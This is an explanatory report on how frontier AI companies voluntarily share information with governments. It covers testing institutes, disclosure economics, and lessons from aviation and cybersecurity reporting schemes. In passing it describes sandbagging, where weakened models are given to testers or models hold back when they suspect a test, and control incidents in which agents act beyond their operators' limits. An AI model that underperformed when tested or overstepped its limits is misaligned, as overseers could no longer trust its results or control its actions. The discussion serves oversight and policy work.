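# Voluntary information sharing between AI companies and governments: what is promised and what arrives

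## What AI companies know and how governments can learn it

Voluntary information sharing between AI companies and governments happens when companies that build advanced AI tell public authorities about their systems without being legally required to. A company might publish a safety report with a new product, give government scientists access to the product some weeks before customers get it, or call an official after something has gone wrong. The practice began to take its present form in late 2023, when Britain and the United States started setting up public institutes to test AI models. The two governments still get most of what they know about the strongest models this way.

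The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which the company produces by running text and other data through specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so the developer finds out what the model can do by trying it. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), this often happens only after training has finished or customers already have the model.

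Governments know less about AI models than the companies that build them. After a model is released, officials can buy access like anyone else and read what outside researchers find. Before release, they have only what the company offers and what they learn from former employees or intelligence services. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the worst case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists.

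### What a frontier developer holds

The most direct thing a company can share is the model itself, with varying levels of access. At the most limited level, a tester types requests and reads the answers, which shows a government what an ordinary user could get. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, though, so an official who asks one for help growing a pathogen may learn only that the refusal works. Testers therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version without some or all of its refusals and filters. This lets a government measure the underlying capabilities that a criminal could use after getting past the filters.

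Sharing a model's weights gives a government the most access. The government could then run the model on its own secure computers, study its inner workings and retrain it for experiments. Companies guard weights closely because, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards, often with very little computing power.

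A tester also needs to know which model it is examining. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of open research questions, describes ways a company could make a model score low on tests for dangerous abilities, a practice known as sandbagging. The company could hand over a weaker version or one that still refuses dangerous requests, put little effort into its own tests, or leave out key results. The same paper asks how a developer could prove that the model it sells is the one the testers examined. A government needs at least a version number and a log of later changes to know which versions its results apply to.

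Many current models write out their working before they answer. Developers call this text a reasoning trace, and customers often see only a summary of it. With the full trace a government could look into a low score: did the model lack the skill, or did it write that it was probably in a test and then hold back? (Traces are imperfect evidence. The written working need not match whatever actually produced the answer.)

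Developers test their models throughout training and publish only some of the results. A government that received the rest could compare them with its own test results and could see a dangerous ability developing months before release. It would still have to decide how far to trust them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they chose. Public institutes test models too, so this is an overstatement, but it describes a company's own test results well enough. Even honest scores can be hard to use. According to *The Closing Window*, benchmarks, the field's standard tests, can miss important abilities, so officials struggle to judge the level of risk from a score.

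Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, which is why governments use compute as a stand-in for capability. An official who knew a company's compute and its plans could have testers ready in time, and could scrutinize more closely any training run above a set size, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends. *The Closing Window* recommends that companies report their hardware stocks as well.

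Safeguard design means how a company's filters, refusals and monitoring work. Government experts who had the details could attack the safeguards and tell the company about any weaknesses they found. Companies publish only an outline because anyone else with the details could attack the safeguards without reporting the weaknesses.

Companies also have information about incidents such as security breaches, in which an outsider breaks in, possibly to steal a model's weights. A government that heard of a breach could warn other developers and might recognise the intruder from intelligence that no company has. Companies need this help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that the defences required against the most capable attackers were far beyond what leading companies had and would take years to build.

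An incident can also start with the AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), provides the current American definitions. It concerns agents, which are models with tools that let them carry out tasks on their own. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. If an attacker planted the instruction, the action counts as instructed. The guidance distinguishes control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another firm's network, but an agent that makes a payment without permission causes a control incident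 without any hacking. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Misuse by a human user falls outside that definition, although people often call it an AI incident too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) groups attacks on AI systems with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so two officials who both ask for "incident reports" may want different documents. With a prompt report of any of these, a government could warn the people affected and notice when two companies have had the same failure. The report's timing depends on the detection delay, from the event to the company's discovery of it, and the notification delay, from that discovery to when the company tells the government or the people affected.

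Some models never reach the public, or reach it months after staff have begun using them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies increasingly use such models for AI research, with limited outside oversight. It groups what developers should disclose about these models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A government with that information could judge risks that a test timed to the release date would miss. The government could also ask for continuous testing of internal models, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends, or interview technical staff.

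### Four routes to a government

Publication is the simplest route. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, test results and safeguards. Officials see the card when everyone else does. The company chooses what to include, and has to assume that rivals and attackers will also read it.

Companies can share much more detail confidentially with a testing institute than they can publicly. Government scientists may get pre-deployment access, which lets them use a model before the company releases it, and can ask the people who built it questions. Charnock and colleagues' framework applies to both public system cards and private periodic reports.

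A company can also go to the security agencies, whose classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers makes possible some tests that a civilian institute could not run alone. Secrecy complicates other tests, because to find out whether a model knows a nuclear secret, a tester has to compare its answer with the secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of how developers could take part in sensitive tests without leaking classified data.

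Finally, companies share information with each other. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* expects this to save some resources, since safety research is technical and competes for limited computing budgets. One developer might warn another about a new attack, and a government would learn of it only later, if one of them decided to pass the warning on. Officials have less say over what arrives and when than they do with the other three routes.

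### The public bodies and their names

Britain's AI testing institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which a government witness gave as its former name in evidence to the UK Parliament. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025; the abbreviation UK AISI stands for both names. In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*.

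UK AISI is not a regulator. It has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Its counterpart on the security side is the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ.

The American institute has had three names. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) announced that it would remain within NIST. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*),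 and that autumn the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISSI's job is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In June 2026 it still had no statute of its own. That month, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law, with $20 million a year from fiscal 2027. Congress had given it at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

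An office that depends on executive decisions can also come under new supervision quickly. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. In November, the Associated Press found that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A company that shares a test result with CAISSI therefore has reason to ask who else will read it.

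Some sharing inside the government is by design. The institute chairs TRAINS, a taskforce on testing AI for national security, which started in November 2024 with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. By May 2026 more than ten agencies took part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They include the National Security Agency (NSA), which now has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has the same initials as a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. Abroad, Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar institutes. The institutes' international network has replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science".

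### From a pledge to a statute

Arrangements between companies and these bodies differ in how hard it is for a company to refuse a request. A pledge is a public promise, and a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps a minister's anger. A signed agreement is more definite because it names the parties and sets terms for access and secrecy. It may be a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions, or in the United States a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a legal form that lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner work together. NIST lists CAISI agreements of both kinds, though the partners in those examples are a non-profit and another federal agency.

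Governments can put pressure on AI companies without a signed agreement. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, and added that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Neither remark created a duty, but companies could take them as a warning. Governments can also apply pressure as customers. CAISI's memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, supports testing models at the point of purchase.

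A company can lawfully refuse to share information with a government unless a statute requires it to. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act impose such duties, and Britain was considering some in late 2026. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a proposed clause would let the British government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

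"Voluntary" covers pledges, signed agreements and official pressure, because in each case a company can decline without breaking a law. This legal test doesn't measure how free the choice feels, and a developer that fears losing government contracts may have less room to refuse than one that faces a statute with small fines. The test still matters in practice because a government that depends on consent can lose it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that UK AISI's voluntary arrangements guarantee neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It also notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, which makes compulsion difficult.

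### Secrecy

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and training methods are obvious examples. Careless disclosure can end trade secret protection, so a company that shares them with a government will want non-disclosure terms that specify who may see the material, for what purpose, and whether the institute must ask before publishing.

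The other worry is freedom-of-information law, which lets outsiders request government records. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified records. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has exemptions for information received in confidence and for commercial interests, and it shields material from the intelligence agencies almost completely. Requesters can challenge a refusal, however, so companies may ask for a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from penalties or lawsuits over what it reports, or prevents the information from being published. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers one for information about cyber threats. A draft federal AI bill would extend that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

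The secrecy that makes a company willing to share information also prevents the public from checking what it shared. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

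The table sets out who would receive what in principle, if a company chose to share by each route.

| Information | Publication | Testing institute | Security agencies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, by query | Anyone, after release | UK AISI or CAISSI testers, before release | Agency testers, for classified questions | Rival developers, as customers or test partners |
| Reduced-safeguard model | Nobody, as a rule | Institute testers, for a limited time | Agency testers, on secure systems | Rival safety teams, under contract |
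| Weights | Anyone, if the company releases them openly | Institute researchers, on secure machines | Agency researchers, on classified machines | Business partners, under licence |
| Reasoning traces | Readers of a system card: extracts | Institute testers: full traces | Agency testers: full traces from classified tests | Rival safety teams: examples of a problem |
| Internal test results | Readers of a system card: a selection | Institute scientists: full results and methods | Weapons and cyber specialists: results in their field | Rival safety teams: test methods, some results |
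| Training compute and plans | The public: rough figures | Institute managers: dates and scale, to prepare tests | Agency staff: plans and sites that need protection | Nobody, as a rule |
| Safeguard design | The public: an outline | Institute testers: enough detail to attack it | Agency testers: detail and known bypasses | Rival security teams: known bypasses |
| Security breaches | Customers and public: a notice, often after repair | Institute staff: which models the breach affected | Investigators: technical traces of the intruder | Rival security teams: the same traces, as a warning |
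| Control incidents and near-misses | The public: an account after the event | Institute staff: logs and the agent's actions | Cyber responders: systems at risk | Affected firms: a warning, which they may pass on |
| Misuse by users | The public: periodic summaries | Institute staff: patterns and failed safeguards | Investigators: details of suspected offenders | Rival security teams: methods to watch for |
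| Models used only inside the company | The public: a general description | Institute testers: access and regular reports | Agency staff: abilities that bear on national security | Nobody, as a rule |

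## Voluntary reporting before AI: economic theory, aviation and cybersecurity

A company that may lawfully withhold bad news has to decide whether sharing it is worthwhile. Economists were modelling that decision decades before governments began asking AI companies for test results, and by then two American reporting schemes had tested it in practice. Economists first showed that, under certain conditions, firms reveal everything, including bad news, even when no law requires it.

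### When silence gives the news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product, so the salesman discloses everything, a result economists call unravelling.

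Suppose many firms each have a safety score, spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers pay more for a safer product but can't see a firm's score unless the firm publishes it. If every firm stays silent, buyers expect the average, which is 50, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. Once those firms have published, the remaining scores lie between 0 and 50, and buyers expect 25 from the silent firms. Firms above 25 then gain by publishing, and once they do, buyers expect 12.5 from the rest. Each round halves the silent group, until only firms that scored 0 have nothing to gain by publishing.

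The argument needs strong assumptions: publishing is free, buyers know that every firm has a score, and firms can stay silent but can't lie. Economists call information that firms can withhold but not falsify "hard information", and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives an audit as an example. An AI company that gives testers a deliberately weakened model violates the assumption that firms can't lie.

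Buyers also need a way to punish a seller's silence. If they suspect the worst, they can pay less or go elsewhere. An official at a testing institute may be just as suspicious of a silent company, but if the institute has no legal powers and buys nothing, the suspicion does the company little harm.

### Costly news and missing news

Even for a firm with a good score, publishing takes staff time and may reveal a method to rivals. Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of publishing to the model. Suppose this cost is equivalent to c points, so a firm with score x gets x − c if it publishes. If every firm below x stays silent, buyers expect a silent firm to have a score of x/2. A firm exactly on the boundary does equally well either way, so x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c.

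With a cost of 20 points, every firm that scored below 40 stays silent, and buyers correctly expect those firms to average 20. At a cost of 50, even a firm with a perfect score gains nothing by publishing. The firms with the worst scores stop publishing first, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about dangers.

Cutting the cost of disclosure from 20 points to 5 would shrink the silent group from 40% of firms to 10%. An expected penalty of 15 points for silence, meaning the fine multiplied by the firm's chance of getting caught, would have the same effect. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) models firms that still weigh costs against benefits when the law requires them to disclose. What they reveal depends partly on the size of the damages and on how important information must be before the law requires its disclosure.

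Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when disclosing it would not harm the business. One answer is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that some sellers have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it, so sellers with bad results can stay silent and pass for them.

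Suppose that half of 1,000 firms have no test result. Those 500 firms would average 50 if somebody tested them. Suppose also that tested firms stay silent when they score below some threshold t. Buyers can't separate the two groups, so they value every silent firm at the average of both. The threshold settles where that average equals t:

(50 + t²/200) / (1 + t/100) = t

This simplifies to t² + 200t = 10,000, so t is about 41.4. Roughly 207 firms have scores below that and don't disclose them. Buyers know that some firms are withholding low scores, but they can't tell those firms from the 500 that have no score.

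Being able to hide bad results also reduces a firm's incentive to test. When unravelling works, a firm without a result looks like the worst firm on the market, so a test raises its value by 50 points on average. When firms can hide bad results, an untested firm is worth 41.4 points to buyers. A firm that tests in private and publishes only a good result is worth 58.6 on average, so testing gains it just 17.2 points. The firm does better not to test if the test costs more than that, or if a plaintiff could later use a bad result to prove that the firm knew of a danger.

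AI companies are in a similar position, since outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run. If a government hears nothing about a model's ability to help with biological weapons, it can't tell whether the company got a bad result or didn't run the test. A list of the tests a company had run, even without the scores, would restore some of the pressure to disclose, because officials would know that the company had results to share.

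### Letting others report

The disclosures discussed so far mainly affect the reputation of the firm that makes them, whereas a warning about a new attack mostly benefits other firms. Suppose there are ten companies, and a company that reports loses 3 points while each of the other nine gains 1. If all ten report, each gains 9 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 6. A company that stays silent while the others report keeps all 9. Every company therefore has an incentive to stay silent, but if they all do, none of them gains anything.

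*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analysed free-riding in computer security. Sharing can improve every firm's security, but a firm that counts on the others' efforts may spend too little on its own security and share no information. Network Computing described the same behaviour in the sharing groups of the time, where members typically waited for others to go first because a report might expose weaknesses in their own organisation.

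A company deciding whether to tell a government about a problem must make several such calculations at once. The table lists the usual incentives on each side.

| Consideration | Reason to disclose | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Outsiders assume the worst about silence | Outsiders can't tell bad news from no news |
| Rivals | A rival's accident could damage trust in the whole industry | Rivals could learn of a weakness or copy a method |
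| Lawsuits and penalties | The law may reduce penalties for those who report | The report may become evidence against the company |
| What comes back | Officials may offer warnings, technical help or classified knowledge | The company may get the warnings without contributing |
| Discovery | Somebody else may reveal the problem, and concealment looks worse | The problem may never come out |
| Future regulation | Good voluntary reporting may persuade lawmakers that they need no statute | Alarming reports may persuade them that they do |
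| Effort | A short form takes minutes | Lawyers and engineers may spend weeks on a full account |

### Aviation: a receiver without the power to punish

In April 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, opened a national scheme that helped solve some of these problems, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA (2021) traces the system to an accident in the 1970s. Pilots had told their own company about a hazard, but there was no mechanism for warning other airlines.

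The FAA wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but it was also the body that punished them. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would stop people from trusting the scheme, so it asked NASA to act as a third party. The FAA pays for the scheme and grants the legal protection, while NASA receives the reports.

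Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can all report an unsafe event or a hazard. Reports are confidential but not anonymous, so an analyst can contact the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the names of people and companies and any other identifying details. It puts selected reports in a public database and issues alerts about possible hazards.

People who file reports get two protections. First, the FAA promises not to use a qualifying report in disciplinary action, and NASA promises not to provide one for that purpose. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation by some other means, a pilot who has filed a report can avoid a fine or a licence suspension under conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The pilot must prove that they filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of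 it. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify.

This makes a report a form of insurance. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace may not know whether a controller noticed. Filing a report takes little time and removes the likely penalty if the controller did. The incentive works because the FAA can detect violations on its own and punish them. If it never punished anyone, a promise of leniency would give pilots no reason to report.

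By September 2017 the scheme had received more than 1,485,000 reports and was receiving about 7,944 a month, or 378 each working day, according to NASA. It had issued over 6,350 alerts, roughly one for every 230 reports. When the total was 1.4 million, NASA said it had never revealed a reporter's identity. The agency expected more than 100,000 reports in 2023 and took the high number as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That reading is plausible, but the number of reports rises with people's willingness to report as well as with the number of hazards, so it can't show whether flying became safer.

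Air traffic controllers provide some evidence that protection matters. They later got a voluntary scheme of their own, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, which feeds NASA's database. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, found that controllers filed far more reports than they had before, and NASA officials thought the new reports were also more candid and detailed. (A new scheme brings publicity and training too, so the legal protection may not deserve all the credit.)

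Some airlines run their own, smaller reporting schemes. A NASA paper, *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, describes programmes in which the FAA gives limited immunity to pilots who report mistakes to their own company, usually under an agreement between the airline, the FAA and the pilots' union. These closed schemes collect details about one organisation that staff might rarely send to a national body.

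Even a trusted scheme needs enough staff to process the reports it receives. InvestigateWest found in an older article that about ten part-time experts reviewed every ASRS report within three days but could fully process only 20% of them. Full processing meant contacting the person who filed the report, writing a summary and posting it in the database. The scheme's director said that its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept reaching new records.

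### Cybersecurity: legal protection and few contributors

Aviation's scheme protects individuals, whereas the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tried to get companies to share, mainly by addressing their legal fears. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies cannot be sued for sharing information about cyber threats under the act. Competitors can exchange warnings without breaking antitrust law, which limits cooperation between rivals. The shared information is also exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

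The civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing in March 2016. An indicator is a technical fact that helps defenders recognise an attack, such as the internet address of a malicious server. To take part, a company signs an agreement and connects a server to the system. Software and analysts check each submitted indicator for personal information, and the system sends it to the other participants. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, from Congress's audit office, credits the 2015 act with giving companies a readily available way to share, which they had lacked. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, was already building the service under other powers.

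Few of the organisations that signed up to receive indicators also shared them. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, found that only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The auditors called the shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information.

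The auditors interviewed 17 participants, and 11 said that the indicators they received lacked the context needed to decide what to do, including six of the seven private companies. Five of the 17 found the service effective or helpful. CISA had no dedicated staff for the service in those two years, and its manager, who had many other duties, cut the time she spent on it from half to a fifth.

Later audits recorded rises and falls in the numbers. The table uses figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

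| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The totals are a poor guide to how widely companies shared. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that CISA could not validate the 2020 jump when auditors asked. The Record reported that the collapse by 2022 came largely from one federal agency, which stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system. The 2024 recovery came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators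 in the public collection. The service cost about $1 million a month to run.

The auditors' later evidence on whether the service is useful is limited. In 2025 they asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, all private organisations. Those the auditors interviewed called the service useful, but organisations that had lost interest were presumably less likely to reply.

These figures cover one government service. The act also protects companies that warn each other directly or through an industry group, and the auditors did not count those exchanges, so the act may have done more good than the figures suggest. The results are still discouraging for a government that wants information from companies, because nearly every participant received information without sharing any, even after Congress had removed most of the legal obstacles.

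In 2022 Congress added mandatory reporting to the voluntary sharing it had encouraged in the 2015 act. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires certain organisations to tell the government about cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service sees the two laws as complements. The 2015 act supports a continuous exchange that may prevent attacks, while the 2022 act produces occasional one-way reports about attacks that have already happened.

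### A law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the 2015 act to last ten years, and its protections lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress restored them on 12 November, in the bill that reopened the federal government after a shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026. They lapsed again for a few days, until a funding law of 3 February extended them to 30 September 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). A later stopgap funding bill extended them to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

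Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, won't support a long extension of the law without a provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies over users' speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). That dispute has little to do with information sharing. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, arguing that AI had shortened the time between when a software flaw is discovered and when it is used in an attack. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version of the bill included the renewal and the Senate version did not.

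The lapses were a rough test of how much the legal protection mattered. Companies kept sharing during the first lapse but had to reassess their legal risks, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, reports that the security chief of a health industry sharing group saw less willingness to tell the government about threats, and that a software trade association's members brought lawyers into more discussions before sharing.

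Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers from sharing. Both accounts could be true if established groups kept sharing out of habit and trust while their lawyers grew more cautious with officials. None of these sources gives a count of reports before and during the lapse. The first lapse also coincided with the shutdown, and Daniel blamed a separate fall in government alerts on cuts to staff and budgets, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the law's lapse caused.

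The act would fit AI companies only partly even if Congress made it permanent. It doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel thought its existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but wanted an update to include distillation attacks, in which someone copies the abilities of another company's model by training their own on its answers. The act deals with threats to computer systems, so a developer that discovered its own model could help someone make a pathogen would need protection from somewhere else. This is one reason lawmakers and researchers have since proposed safe harbours for AI.

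### From pilots to a handful of AI companies

Both schemes offered legal protection, but the aviation scheme received thousands of reports a month from individuals, while the cybersecurity scheme relied on a few large contributors. The most likely reason is that pilots gained more from their own reports than companies did. A pilot who files a report gets personal protection against a penalty, whatever other pilots do. A company that submitted an indicator mostly helped others, and it could receive everyone else's indicators without submitting any. This is almost exactly the free-riding problem that Gordon and colleagues described.

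The organization receiving the reports also mattered. NASA could not punish pilots, and it kept its promise of confidentiality for decades. Its experienced aviation staff could call the person who filed a vague report and get enough detail to turn it into a useful warning. The indicator service had no dedicated staff in its early years and sent out data that many recipients found hard to use. Legal stability probably helped aviation too, though no one has compared the schemes closely enough to say how much each difference contributed.

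The comparison between aviation and frontier AI developers is weakest on anonymity. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who wrote it because thousands of pilots could have. Only a few companies are at the frontier, so an account of an unusual failure in a very capable model may identify its developer however carefully the recipient edits it. A government could promise to keep the report secret instead, but then it couldn't warn the public or other developers in much detail.

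Immunity is also a weaker incentive for AI companies. The FAA had real penalties to waive, but an AI company that breaks no law by staying silent may face none. A government could still protect such a company from private lawsuits or from publication of what it reports. This would reduce the company's fear of reporting, which lowers c in the disclosure model, but it would not create a penalty for silence.

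Commercial rivalry gives AI companies a reason to withhold information that pilots don't have when they report their own mistakes. A developer that reports a dangerous new skill in its model also reveals how far its research has got, and perhaps how it got there. But the same finding may impress investors. A company might therefore publicise a frightening ability and stay quiet about a failed safeguard, although a government needs to know about both.

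Free-riding should be harder among five companies than in a group of 300 participants, where one silent member goes unnoticed. Officials can see which of the five has sent nothing, and the other four can refuse to share with it. But having so few participants also leaves a government dependent on each company. The indicator service lost most of its volume when one agency stopped contributing, and a testing institute would face a similar loss if a leading developer withdrew.

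A closer copy of the aviation scheme would take reports from people who work at AI companies, since in aviation individual pilots and mechanics wrote to NASA. An engineer who had seen a safeguard fail could describe it to a body with no power over the company or the engineer's career. People who report would need protection from retaliation by their employer as well as from state penalties. Confidentiality would be harder to keep than in aviation, because only a small team may know about an incident, and the company would know who was on it.

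## The public promises of 2023 and 2024 and how far they were kept

When AI companies made their first collective promises to governments, they had no neutral body like NASA to report to and no legal protection for what they reported. Some made commitments to the White House in 2023, and a larger group made commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, added a code of conduct that companies can publish reports on. For about fifteen months the United States also had a compulsory scheme. Researchers have since scored how well the companies kept their promises, but they could use only what the companies had made public.

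### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI did not sign.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) includes a commitment by companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on trust and safety risks, dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The detailed text is much narrower than this title. It commits companies only to create or join a forum that develops shared safety standards. That forum "can facilitate" exchanges about new capabilities and threats, and the companies will "engage closely with governments" as appropriate. The text doesn't specify what a company must send, to which office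 or by when, so a company could join a forum, tell no government anything and still claim to have kept the commitment.

The commitment on public reports is easier to check, because outsiders can at least see whether a report exists. Companies promised to publish one for every significant new model they released, covering its safety tests, limitations, effects on problems such as bias, and results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. But the commitment sets no deadline, and a company may leave out results on dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible.

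It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. In July 2023 the commitments about particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers almost every flagship model since. If it means the date of release, a company need not report on a new model that is slightly weaker than a rival's. For the companies that signed in September, the test instead compared a new model with the company's own best one.

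The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until such rules took effect. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement carried by PBS, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Reports the US government could demand

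President Joe Biden added a legal reporting duty on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Under the order, the Commerce Department was to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, very powerful general-purpose models. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute.

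The order was far more specific than the White House commitments. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists what developers had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to improve them
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

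Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

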